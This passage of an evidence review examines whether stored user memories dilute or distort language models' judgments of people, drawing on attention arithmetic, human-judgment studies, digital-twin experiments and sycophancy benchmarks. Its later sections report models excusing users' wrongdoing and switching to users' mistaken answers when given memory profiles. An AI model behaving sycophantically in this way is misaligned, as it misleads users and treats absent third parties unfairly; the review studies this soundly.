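There is a mathematical reason to expect irrelevant text to weaken relevant text. Language models of this kind read their context through components called attention heads. For each token, a head scores the tokens it can read, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the information at those tokens. If one relevant token scores s points higher than n other tokens that all have the same score, its weight is

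weight = eˢ ÷ (eˢ + n)

With s at 5, eˢ is about 148. Among 100 competing tokens, the relevant token gets 148 ÷ 248, or 0.60 of the weight. Among 10,000, it gets 148 ÷ 10,148, or 0.015, even though it is just as relevant and no competing token has become more relevant. Its share would be much larger if the head distinguished more sharply between tokens.

| Equal competitors | Weight if the score is 5 higher | Weight if the score is 10 higher |
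|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.995 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.69 |

A model can learn to produce a score high enough to keep a weight of 0.60 when the number of competitors grows a hundredfold. The score only has to rise from 5 to about 9.6, because the natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6.

The loss could also build up from layer to layer. In *TestHallVQA*, Yu and Zhang (2026) give a rough theory of this for models that read images of relevant and irrelevant pages. If each layer preserves a share η of the relevant information, L layers preserve ηᴸ. Even at η = 0.99, a model with 80 layers would preserve only about 45%. But this assumes that later layers never filter out irrelevant information that earlier ones let in. Yu and Zhang also note that attention generally stays concentrated on the relevant tokens, so it spreads less than the number of tokens alone would suggest.

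Real models differ from the calculation in other ways too. Their irrelevant tokens do not all get the same score. Each model also has many attention heads, so if one spreads its weight over the whole context, another can still pick out the line about the missed deadlines and pass it on. A model that reasons in writing can also restate the important facts close to its answer.

Some attention heads counteract distraction. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) rebuilt the test with inconsequential clauses and traced the errors inside Llama-3.3-70B to layers 23 to 36 of 80, where the model appears to select which calculations to do. Among the heads in those layers that attend to the irrelevant clause, 163 pushed the model toward using it and 134 pushed against.

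Doubling the output of the 134 opposing heads corrected 51% of the wrong answers, compared with 19% for a similar number of random heads from other layers. Doubling the output of the 163 heads that had favored the clause also corrected 33%, so the two groups don't simply increase or reduce distraction. A single short clause caused these errors, which makes them hard to explain by attention spread over thousands of tokens. Spread-out attention can't explain the experiment with blocked filler either, because the filler there got no attention weight.

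The weights in the formula add up to 1, as they do in the averaging explanation of human dilution, but an attention head averages pieces of internal information, while a judge who dilutes averages opinions. If the line about the deadlines gets little weight in one head, the model may overlook it, misread it or recover it through another head. The formula doesn't imply that the final verdict on the colleague will be closer to the middle of the scale.

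### Judging harmful sentences in long inputs

Most of these tasks test recall or calculation. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, tested judgment. They mixed toxic, offensive or hateful sentences with harmless ones in a numbered list and asked three small open models to identify the harmful ones by number. Most of the sentences came from social media. The main tests used lists of 600 to 6,000 tokens, a range that includes many realistic memory profiles.

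When Llama-3-8B judged sentences one at a time, it flagged too many as harmful. In one collection, it flagged 37% of the comments when only 11% were toxic. When it judged a whole list, the share it flagged was much closer to the true share, so the surrounding sentences seem to have helped it estimate how common harm was.

When Ghorbanpour and Fraser kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, the models found fewer of the harmful sentences, and a smaller share of the sentences they flagged were really harmful. The smaller share is partly arithmetic. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful sentences and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. With 10 harmful sentences in a list of 20, 9 of the 10 flagged are really harmful. With 10 in a list of 200, only 9 of the 28 flagged are, although the judge is as good as before. This arithmetic does not explain why the models found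 fewer harmful sentences. They flagged roughly the right number of sentences but increasingly picked the wrong ones.

Models generally detected harmful sentences most easily near the start, and they detected open abuse more easily than veiled abuse. If stored memories work the same way, a model would tend to miss a hint of a past crisis halfway down a profile when the user asks whether she can stop her medication. That would be a more serious error than giving a slightly milder opinion of a colleague.

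The experiment is still only an analogy. The models had to give a verdict on every sentence, so a longer list meant more work as well as more irrelevant text, whereas an assistant judging the colleague gives one verdict however many facts it has stored. Larger models might also do better than the three tested, which had only 7 to 8 billion parameters.

### What tests with one right answer leave out

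Unlike an arithmetic problem, a judgment about a colleague usually doesn't have one right answer. A test that checks only whether an answer is right misses any dilution that leaves the verdict unchanged. It would also miss an assistant agreeing with a user more because it knew more about her.

A model might also subtract the small kiwis but ignore the user's diet when judging her colleague, because a diet doesn't look like evidence about anyone's work. A poor score on arithmetic problems with misleading clauses is therefore weak evidence that irrelevant details would dilute a model's judgments of people.

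In *Sorting through the noise*, Pandia and Ettinger (2021) came closer to measuring dilution because they recorded the probability of the right answer as well as whether the model preferred it. They told early models such as BERT and GPT-2 that Sebastian lives in France and had them complete a sentence about the capital of his country. Adding that he had visited Indonesia sharply lowered the probability of "Paris". Adding that someone else lived in Indonesia did too, which suggests that the models confused facts about different people.

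Facts unrelated to countries, such as Sebastian driving a car or writing poetry, had a milder effect. The models usually still gave "Paris" a higher probability than other capitals, but that probability fell steadily as the researchers added more of these facts. This resembles dilution, since the answer stays the same while the support for it weakens. But a word's probability also depends on what kind of word is likely to come next, so a lower probability for "Paris" doesn't necessarily reflect lower confidence about where Sebastian lives.

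Even this experiment's task had a right answer. No experiment in this section had a model rate how reliable, kind or capable a person was, with and without irrelevant facts, and measured how far the rating moved from neutral.

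## Whether knowing more about a person improves predictions

Relevant facts about a person are harder to identify than relevant sentences in an arithmetic problem, because almost any fact could be slightly connected with what the person will do. For example, someone who trains for a half marathon may be a little more persistent than average. In studies comparing predictions based on a little information about a person with predictions based on a lot, more information sometimes helped a great deal, sometimes made no difference and occasionally made the predictions worse.

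### Confidence that grows faster than accuracy

In 1965, the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 judges, some of them practicing clinical psychologists, the life story of a real young man in four installments. The first was a short paragraph of basic facts. The others covered his childhood, his years as a student, and his time in the army and afterward. After each installment, the judges answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about his behavior and attitudes, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Each question had five options, so random guessing would get about 20% right.

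The judges got 26% right after the first installment and 28% after the last, while their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%. Their overconfidence therefore grew from 7 points to 25, although they had learned nothing false. The study used only one person's case, and he may have been unusually hard to predict.

*Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) tested whether meeting a person improves predictions about them. In the first study, 76 students each interviewed a fellow student for 20 minutes and then predicted that student's grade average for one semester. They also saw the student's earlier grade average, which the experimenters told them was the best predictor available. Most then predicted the grade average of a second student, whom they had not interviewed.

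Predictions made without an interview correlated with actual grades at 0.61, compared with 0.31 for those made with one. Using the earlier grade average as the prediction would have given a correlation of 0.65.

In about a third of the interviews, the student answering the questions switched halfway through to a secret rule based on the first letters of the last two words of each question, so the answers were effectively random. On a scale from 1 to 4, interviewers still rated these interviews an average of 3.31 for valuable information, compared with 3.00 for interviews with truthful yes-or-no answers, though the difference was not statistically significant.

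In a second study, 64 students watched recorded interviews, and the interviews did not lower their accuracy. The correlation between predicted and actual grades was 0.28 with an interview and 0.26 without. Interviews still lowered accuracy when Dana and colleagues combined the two studies, but the students were predicting only 15 different semester averages in all, so a few people with erratic grades could have changed the result.

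The researchers attributed the loss of accuracy to dilution, but they did not measure whether the interviews made predictions less extreme. Moving every prediction halfway toward the average grade would have kept the students in the same order and left the correlation unchanged. The correlation fell because the interviewers raised some predictions and lowered others for reasons that had little to do with grades.

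Dana and colleagues give an example of how this happens. A hiring panel admired a candidate for staying composed after arriving 25 minutes late, but she had been given a later starting time and thought she was early. An assistant that read similar meaning into a stored note would judge people more erratically, which is a different problem from judging them more mildly.

### When acquaintance helps

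People judge their friends better than they judge strangers. In 1988, David Funder and Randall Colvin compared people who had known someone for at least a year with strangers who had watched that person on videotape for about five minutes. The acquaintances' descriptions agreed much better with the person's self-description, although the strangers also did better than chance.

Even half an hour of observation improves judgments about a person. *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter by Funder, describes a 1998 experiment in which judges watched between 5 and 30 minutes of recorded conversation. The correlation between their judgments and the targets' self-descriptions was 0.21 after 5 minutes and 0.27 after 30. Agreement among the judges hardly changed, going from 0.24 to 0.26. Funder attributes this to first impressions relying on stereotypes that most judges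 share, so people can agree and still be wrong. For the same reason, an assistant giving the same judgment several times is weak evidence that the judgment is right.

The benefit of knowing more about a person levels off. Letzring, Wells and Funder found in 2006 that people judged someone's personality more accurately after interacting with them for 50 minutes or three hours than after no interaction, but three hours was no better than 50 minutes.

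Assistants read about people rather than watch them, but the review *Capturing Behavior in Small Doses* found only one study of how accuracy changes with the amount of text people read. In that study, readers judged college students' personalities from two-page personal narratives, which the researchers had divided into fifths. Reading more of the narrative made judgments of extraversion, agreeableness and openness more accurate, though not at every step. For neuroticism, a tendency toward worry and low moods, readers were more accurate with any of the shorter versions than with the whole narrative. When they read only the last fifth, their judgments of neuroticism were not accurate at all, and adding it to the rest made their judgments less accurate.

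These findings probably conflict partly because the judges had to predict different things. Oskamp asked judges about one man's specific behavior and attitudes, while Dana and colleagues asked about grades, which a short chat reveals little about. In the acquaintance studies, judges rated broad traits, and researchers mostly compared those ratings with people's self-descriptions. Friends may do well on that test partly because they have heard how a person sees herself.

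An assistant's memory also consists largely of what the user has said about herself, so it should help the assistant describe her as she sees herself. That is useful if she asks which job she would enjoy, but less so if she asks whether she was selfish to skip a wedding, because the answer may depend on whether she sees herself accurately.

The acquaintance effect also depends on knowing the person being judged. An assistant with forty facts about the user still knows little about the colleague who missed two deadlines. The user's own view of him may not be much more accurate than a stranger's. Coworkers' ratings of conscientiousness, the personality trait closest to reliability, agree with people's self-ratings only slightly better than strangers' ratings do.

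### How a statistical model uses weak clues

In *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell trained a statistical model to predict personality from seemingly trivial information, the pages people had liked on Facebook. They used data from 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the questionnaire scores, compared with 0.49 for judgments by the volunteers' Facebook friends.

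More Likes made the model more accurate. According to the University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection*, the model needed 10 Likes to do better than a work colleague, 70 for a friend or roommate, 150 for a family member and 300 for a spouse. The average user had about 227 Likes.

The comparison somewhat favors the model, because it learned from the same kind of score the researchers used to test it. The friends had no such training and answered a questionnaire with only ten items. Even so, the steady improvement shows that many weak clues can add up to a good prediction.

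Suppose a single Like has a correlation of 0.05 with openness, which is far too weak for anyone to notice in daily life. If k Likes of this strength are unrelated to each other, the best combination of them has a correlation of

combined correlation = 0.05 × √k

With 100 Likes, that gives 0.5. The real gain is smaller because Likes overlap. Someone who likes one jazz musician often likes several, so the later Likes add little information.

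The clues add up only if each one gets roughly the right weight. *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being*, which reuses the predictions, identifies the method as LASSO regression. It chooses the weights that minimize

Σ (actual score − predicted score)² + λ × Σ |weight|

The first part is the prediction error. The second is a penalty on every weight, scaled by λ. A Like that doesn't reduce the error enough to offset its penalty gets a weight of exactly zero. The model can therefore ignore an observation, an ability that the theorem about free information assumes and human judges often lack. The researchers also used cross-validation, testing the model's predictions on people whose scores it had not learned from.

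Sample size matters as much as the method. The typical error in an estimated correlation is about 1 ÷ √N, where N is the number of people. With 86,220 people, the error is about 0.003, so a correlation of 0.05 is easy to detect. With 400 people, the error is 0.05, as large as the correlation itself. A person judging from experience has known a few hundred people at most and has rarely found out their true scores. Kosinski adds that people tend to give too much weight to one or two examples.

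An assistant reading forty stored facts differs from both the model and the friend. It has learned from far more text about people than anyone could read, but not from thousands of users' memories paired with the right answers to questions such as whether the user was ready to lead a bigger team.

### Language models with short and long profiles

Some researchers prompt language models to answer questions as a particular person would, often calling the result a digital twin. These experiments vary how much the model knows about the person, so they come closer to user memory than anything above. Evaluating them requires three separate measures. Individual accuracy is how well the predictions match each person's answers. Spread is how much the predictions vary from person to person, compared with how much the real answers vary. Bias is the difference between the average prediction and the average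 real answer. Dilution would reduce the spread, and distortion would usually create bias.

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 to predict their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and their choices in five economic games played for real money. The participants repeated the survey and games two weeks later, which shows how consistent their own responses are.

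| What the model knew about the person | Survey answers predicted correctly | Average error in the games (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| A short paragraph the person wrote | 59.7% | 0.27 |
| The interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 0.29 |
| The interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% | 0.21 |

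Giving everyone the most common answer would match 59.3% of the survey answers, so demographics were almost useless for telling people apart. The paragraph describing the person's background and personality, which is the closest of these inputs to a short memory profile, was no better. The interview added nine percentage points.

An older figure of 85% for the interviews still circulates. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this was the model's accuracy as a share of people's consistency with their own answers over two weeks, not the share of answers the model got right. The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% on that scale with the current numbers.

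Most of the benefit came from a small part of the interview. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each transcript, leaving about 1,300 words, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, still about three quarters of the gain over demographics. Accuracy was 68.7% when they replaced the transcript with a bullet-point summary written by a language model. A summary can therefore keep nearly all the useful information, at least when the model writes it from a long interview rather than from scattered remarks about everyday tasks.

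The interviews stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. For the remaining half, thousands of words of personal detail were probably of little use, but accuracy still rose overall. This is an encouraging sign that a strong model can cope with irrelevant facts about a person, though accuracy could have fallen on the questions the interviews didn't cover.

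Richer profiles did not improve predictions in the economic games. The differences in average error were not statistically significant, and even the lowest error, 0.27, was barely below the 0.28 that comes from predicting the average choice for everyone. The correlation between predicted and actual choices was lower with more information, falling from 0.56 with demographics and 0.57 with the short paragraph to between 0.45 and 0.50 with interviews or survey answers. The fall was statistically significant for the two profiles that included survey answers. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews capture how people see themselves and what they value, which may not match what they do when money is involved. Remembering what a user says about her own good intentions could mislead an assistant in the same way.

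*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reported much less encouraging results from a larger set of tests. Its 19 preregistered studies measured 164 outcomes, such as people's attitudes toward hiring algorithms and their willingness to share misinformation. Each twin was a model given one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, about 128,000 characters of text. For comparison, the researchers also tested the model with only 14 demographic facts about the person and with no personal information.

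| What the model knew about the person | Individual accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers, including demographics | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.833. The hundreds of additional answers did not significantly change accuracy. They did make the twins somewhat better at predicting which people would answer higher than others, though the correlation was still weak at 0.197.

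The two studies' results differ partly because they tested different kinds of predictions. Park and colleagues predicted answers about politics, religion and family from interviews that covered people's lives and their views on society. Peng and colleagues deliberately chose new topics, so many of the 500 answers had little to do with the question. They also criticized the original version of the interview study because outsiders could not check how much the transcripts overlapped with the test questions. The current version excludes questions with substantial overlap.

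Whether more information helps may also depend on the model. When Claude Opus 5.5 had only demographics, its answers matched the person's 61% of the time and matched the answers it gave with no information about the person 75% of the time. With the interview and survey answers, its answers matched the person's 73% of the time and its uninformed answers 64% of the time. So a strong model can use a long profile to get beyond generic answers if the profile is relevant to the question.

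Training a model on other people's known answers improves its predictions further. When Park and colleagues gave the open model Qwen3.5-27B both the interview and the survey answers, it predicted 69.0% of the survey answers correctly. After they trained it on other participants' profiles and answers to the same questions, it reached 75.2%. It had the same information about each person both times, but training taught it how much weight to give that information, much as the Facebook model learned the weight of each Like. A version trained with demographics alone reached 62.2%.

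Bias also fell with richer profiles. In the interview study, the average simulated answer differed from the average real answer by 0.31 standard deviations when the model was given demographics, and by 0.16 when it was given the interview and survey answers. In the other study, the twins given 500 answers were still off by 0.35 standard deviations.

Extra detail can increase bias when a language model makes it up. In 2025, Ang Li and colleagues simulated American voters from descriptions that contained varying amounts of detail written by language models. The more detail the models had written, the more the simulated vote shifted toward the Democratic candidate. A memory system that invents traits risks adding words to a profile without adding information about the person.

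### Why a narrow spread is not always dilution

In both studies, the simulated answers varied less from person to person than the real ones. With only demographics, the spread in the interview study was 0.70 times that of the real survey answers. This looks like dilution, because the model seems to be pulling everyone toward the middle. But a judge who knows little about people should make similar predictions about all of them. For predictions with the smallest possible squared error,

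spread of predictions = r × spread of real values

where r is the correlation between the predictions and the real values. Suppose colleagues' reliability scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10. If a judge's information allows a correlation of only 0.2, the best predictions have a standard deviation of 2, and most colleagues should get a score between 48 and 52. If better information raises the correlation to 0.6, the standard deviation of the best predictions rises to 6.

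If the spread is narrow because the judge lacks information, it should widen as the judge learns useful facts, whereas dilution narrows it as the judge learns irrelevant ones. In the interview study, the spread widened from 0.70 to 0.87 as the profiles became more detailed. Most of the added material was useful, however, and its effect could have hidden some dilution from the rest.

A model can also produce a narrow spread by always choosing the most likely answer. If 70% of people like the user would say yes to a question, a model that makes the best guess for each of them predicts yes every time, so its answers don't vary even though it gives full weight to all the information it has. Narrowing also depends on the model. Park and colleagues found little of it in the older GPT-4o, given the same thin demographic profiles.

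The best amount of spread depends on the purpose. Researchers simulating a whole population want the predicted answers to vary as much as real people's do, a ratio of 1. Someone who wants the best guess about one colleague should prefer a smaller ratio, equal to the correlation between predicted and real answers. With the richest profiles, the correlation was about 0.64 on survey questions with ordered answers, and the spread ratio across the survey was 0.87. Those predictions were still too uniform to represent the population, but probably somewhat too extreme as best guesses about individuals.

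Accuracy scores can also hide dilution. If people's answers are spread evenly over a scale from 1 to 7, a model that always answers 4 gets an accuracy of 0.71 on the measure used for the twins, while random answers get 0.62. The constant answer scores higher even though it doesn't distinguish between people. If extra facts helped a model rank people better but also moved all its answers toward the middle, its correlation would rise and its accuracy might barely change. The twins with 500 answers showed this combination, but it would also appear if there were no dilution and the extra answers helped a little.

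### Direct tests of dilution in language models

A direct test would give a language model one diagnostic fact about a person, with and without irrelevant facts, and measure how far the irrelevant facts moved its judgment toward neutral. A brief search found no such experiment, but one may exist, especially in research on hiring or grading, where experimenters often vary the details of an application or essay for other reasons.

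*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) uses "dilution" in a different sense, to mean adding filler sentences to legal questions. It measured whether three OpenAI models still answered correctly. Accuracy held up better in some models than in others, and the same change sometimes raised one model's accuracy while lowering another's. The study did not measure how extreme the models' judgments were.

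The clinical experiment comes closer, since the models made graded judgments about people. Neutral additions left their estimates of patients' risk unchanged, which counts against dilution. But medicine has well-known rules about which findings matter, so a model may ignore a neutral medical update more readily than a fact about a colleague's personality.

The most suggestive evidence comes from another part of the interview study, in which participants and their simulations took part in five published experiments. One was on how much people blame someone depending on what he seemed to intend. The model simulated each participant by reading a profile of them and answering as them, so in the blame experiment the profile described the person judging rather than the person being judged. An assistant is in much the same situation when it has forty facts about its user and she asks about a colleague.

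With only demographics, the simulations reacted far too strongly to whatever the experimenters varied. Across the five experiments, the median effect was 8.2 times as large as in real people. The ratio fell to 5.8 with the short self-written paragraph and to 4.9 with the interview and survey answers. The paragraph had not improved accuracy on the survey, but simulations that included it reacted less strongly to what the experimenters varied. This is what dilution would look like, and here it brought the model closer to human behavior.

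The effect size may have fallen for other reasons. It is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the spread of answers within the groups, so it also falls when the simulated people become more varied. If the richest profiles increased the spread as much in these experiments as they did on the survey, that alone would have reduced the ratio from 8.2 to about 6.6. The model was also instructed to imitate the participant, so it was appropriate for the profile to influence its answer. That justification doesn't apply to an assistant judging the user's colleague.

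## Memory that moves a judgment toward the user's side

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them more than the facts justify. Researchers have tested this kind of distortion far more directly than dilution. If memory strengthens sycophancy, an assistant with a year of notes about a user will judge her quarrels more in her favor than an assistant with none.

Sycophancy is distortion because its direction depends on what the user wants to hear. If the user is angry with her colleague, a sycophantic assistant might raise its estimated probability that he is unreliable from 0.80 to 0.90. If she is defending him, the assistant might lower it to 0.60. Dilution would lower it in both cases. In many experiments on sycophancy, however, the user wants the milder verdict, so we can't always tell from the results whether sycophancy or dilution produced it.

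### Agreement without any memory

Assistants often side with users they have no information about. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested 11 models on several kinds of requests for advice. One set consisted of 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. Readers had decided against the writer of every post in the set, but the models affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of cases on average.

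The matching human figure is 0% because the researchers picked only posts in which readers had condemned the writer. A judge who made mistakes in both directions, without favoring either side, would also score above zero. The general advice questions are better evidence that models lean toward the user. On those questions, human advisers endorsed people's actions 39% of the time, and the models did so considerably more often.

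Cheng and colleagues also had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who talked to a non-sycophantic version, and about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. They also trusted their chatbot more and thought its answers were better, so users are unlikely to complain about this bias.

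An exploratory analysis in the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person in the conflict less often. The colleague who missed two deadlines would be at a disadvantage in such a conversation, because the assistant starts with only the user's account of him.

### Real users and their memory profiles

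Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, measured how giving a model information about a real person affects this tendency. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges replaced their usual assistant with a study chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini. Each student had one continuous conversation with it, averaging 90 queries and about 34,000 tokens. The topics included coursework, cooking, travel and stress.

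The researchers then gave five models ten short scenarios adapted from Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. In one, a traveler goes to sleep in a hotel and leaves a friend who has no visa stuck in the airport for 17 hours. In another, a guest brings animal products to a vegan friend's dinner. Each scenario ends with a question such as "Was I wrong?"

Each model answered with no context, with a student's conversation, with unrelated conversations of the same length, and with a memory profile of up to 20 sentences that a model had condensed from the student's conversation. Jain and colleagues counted an answer as agreement sycophancy if it didn't even suggest that the user had done something wrong.

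| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the student's conversation | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

These changes are regression estimates, in percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro found no fault with the user in 30% of its answers without context and in roughly 75% of its answers with a memory profile.

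In three of the models, a 20-sentence profile had a much larger effect than the long conversation it came from. One likely reason is that the prompt introducing the profile told the model to respond based on the user's personality traits, which the researchers had the profile record. The raw conversation came with no such instruction. Jain and colleagues suggest that being told to personalize may matter more than the information. They could not test the memory features of commercial assistants, which may introduce memories quite differently.

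Unrelated conversations also made some models more sycophantic, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini. These conversations covered factual questions and writing tasks, with nothing about the student. For Gemini, a student's own conversation therefore increased sycophancy by only about 3 points more than an unrelated one did. The Llama figure is less certain because the model produced gibberish after 55% of the unrelated conversations, and the researchers excluded those cases.

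Dilution could produce some of these results. The user was in the wrong in all ten scenarios, and a neutral answer counts as sycophantic because it doesn't mention any fault. A model whose opinion had merely become neutral would therefore score the same as one that flattered the user. But if dilution works by averaging, it should grow with the amount of irrelevant text, and in three models 20 sentences had a far larger effect than 34,000 tokens. Testing scenarios in which the user had behaved well would show which explanation is right, since dilution would weaken the model's approval and sycophancy would not.

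### Agreeing with the user and adopting her viewpoint

The same study measured perspective sycophancy, which is excessive mirroring of the user's viewpoint. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each described a policy the US government could adopt on topics such as immigration, taxes and abortion, once with a student's conversation in the context and once without it. The student then rated from 1 to 4 how closely each description matched their political views.

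Adding the conversation made no significant difference on average, but it did matter when the model could work out the student's politics. To check this, Jain and colleagues had each model guess the student's views and asked the student how accurate the guess was. When the guess was very accurate, the descriptions matched the student's views a quarter to half a point more closely than when the model could infer nothing.

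Agreement sycophancy, measured by how often a model excused the user, had no significant association with how well the model had grasped a student's personality. So unlike echoing a user's views, telling her she did nothing wrong doesn't require knowing anything about her. Even a memory full of recipes could be enough to make a model excuse her if the software tells it to personalize its answers.

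The perspective results are more limited than the agreement results because they cover two models and no memory profiles. It is also harder to say when mirroring is a mistake, because there is no correct choice of policy to describe. A conservative user who gets a conservative example has received a worse answer if she wanted a neutral overview, but not necessarily otherwise.

### When a memory records the user's opinion

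A stored memory can contain the user's opinion on the question she is asking. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such memories on questions that have right answers. They generated conversations in which a simulated user expressed a misconception about science or medicine, or a principle that would excuse an immoral act. Three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep, extracted notes from these conversations, and a model then answered a question on the same subject with either the notes or the full conversation in its context.

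The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly with no context.

| What GPT-5.2 had in its context | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The effect on scientific questions is small, since GPT-5.2 switched to the same wrong answers about 1% of the time when it answered again without context. The effect on moral questions is very large, and other models showed it too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with notes from Mem0.

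The moral questions had two options, so a model that had lost all confidence in its answer would pick the user's option half the time. GPT-5.2's switch rate of 41.2% could therefore be an extreme case of dilution. Dilution can't explain Kimi K2.5's switch rate of 69.8% with Mem0, because random choice would produce only 50%.

The effect seems to come from what the notes omit. The amount of text can't explain it, since Mem0 supplied an average of only 1.3 notes, or 47 tokens, per moral question. The simulated assistant supported the user's mistaken belief in some versions of the conversations and criticized it in others. This made little difference with Mem0, where the model switched 43.7% of the time after support and 42.1% after criticism. With Zep, whose notes seem to retain more of the assistant's side, criticism lowered the rate from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the simulated user gave in to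 the criticism, the rate with Mem0 fell to 6.9%.

Suppose the user complained in June that her colleague was careless, and the assistant pointed out that he was covering two jobs. If the system stores only "User thinks her colleague is careless", the model will have less evidence in his favor in October than it had in June, because the note omits his workload.

The same mechanism helps when the user is right. When the user had expressed a correct belief, models corrected between 72% and 87% of the moral answers they would otherwise have gotten wrong. These percentages are based on few questions, because GPT-5.2, for example, got only about ten of the 200 moral questions wrong without context. But they fit the other results, since the models' answers move toward the user's belief whether or not it is correct.

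All four researchers work at Writer, which sells AI systems, and they tested other companies' memory products, so they may have an interest in finding faults. But their scoring leaves little room for bias because it compares multiple-choice answers with a key.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 200 questions that call for an objective answer. Each question was paired with 4 to 16 memories, some of which recorded the user's beliefs or self-image. The median model failed about 97% of the questions by deferring to those memories, and the best, GPT-5.2, failed 59%.

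These percentages don't measure how often assistants defer to users in everyday use. Pulipaka and colleagues ran an automated search for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and kept the ones that also made models outside the search fail. They asked each question three times and counted it as failed if any of the three answers was bad. If bad answers were independent and equally likely on every question, a model with a failure rate of 59% would give a bad answer only 26% of the time, because 1 − 0.74³ is about 0.59. They write that their sycophancy scenarios approximate the risk in real products, which is hard to reconcile with how they chose them.

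Failures on the benchmark fell substantially when the researchers removed the memories, so the questions alone did not cause them. Being good at using memory also did little to prevent failures. Gemini 3 Pro missed a helpful memory in only 4% of the tests that required one, yet it failed every sycophancy question.

A separate part of PersistBench tests whether memories leak into unrelated subjects. In one kind of failure, which resembles the colleague's case, models sometimes took an attribute of the user and applied it to another person in a parallel situation. The average failure rate on these questions was 45.1%, but these items were also chosen because models failed them. An assistant that made this mistake could attribute the user's fear of failure to her colleague.

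### Which part of a memory causes the shift

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRISK, a benchmark that tests a profile and retrieved memories separately. Thirteen models answered with a profile, with passages from past conversations, with both, and with neither. The profile listed ten attributes, including age, job, health, mood and a stated preference.

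The average "degradation" of 61.7% in sycophancy reported in the study's summary is a drop in points on a scale from 0 to 100, not the share of sycophantic answers. A high score means that a model resisted the user's preferences. The average score fell from 86.9 with no personal information to 25.3 with both the profile and the memories. A language model assigned the scores by comparing each answer with a general one and judging how far the answer had moved toward the user's preferences. The score therefore partly measures how much a model tailored its answer, whether or not the tailoring was a mistake.

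Adding a profile lowered the score by 2.08 points on the judge's original scale from 1 to 5, while adding retrieved memories lowered it by 0.56.

Wang and colleagues then reversed the preference stated in the profile, so that a user who had favored one option now favored the other, and 94.8% of the answers switched sides. This is the clearest evidence that the effect is distortion. The amount of personal information stayed the same and only the preference changed, so dilution would have left the answers roughly the same.

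Unlike any of the PRISK scores, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, separates agreement that is wrong from agreement that is right. Its 3,298 test messages each contain a claim, labeled in advance as supported, refuted or left open by the evidence. An answer counts as inappropriate agreement only if it fails to challenge a claim that needed challenging.

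The researchers wrote each message for a particular invented user. They gave it to 14 models either alone or after other text, such as that user's one-paragraph profile or somebody else's profile.

| Text placed before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| The matching user's profile | +6.97 points |
| A different user's profile | Little change |
| 32,000 tokens on math, science and coding | −1.45 points |
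| 32,000 tokens that included a user's personal conversation | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| The matching profile, then 32,000 tokens on math, science and coding | +2.42 points |

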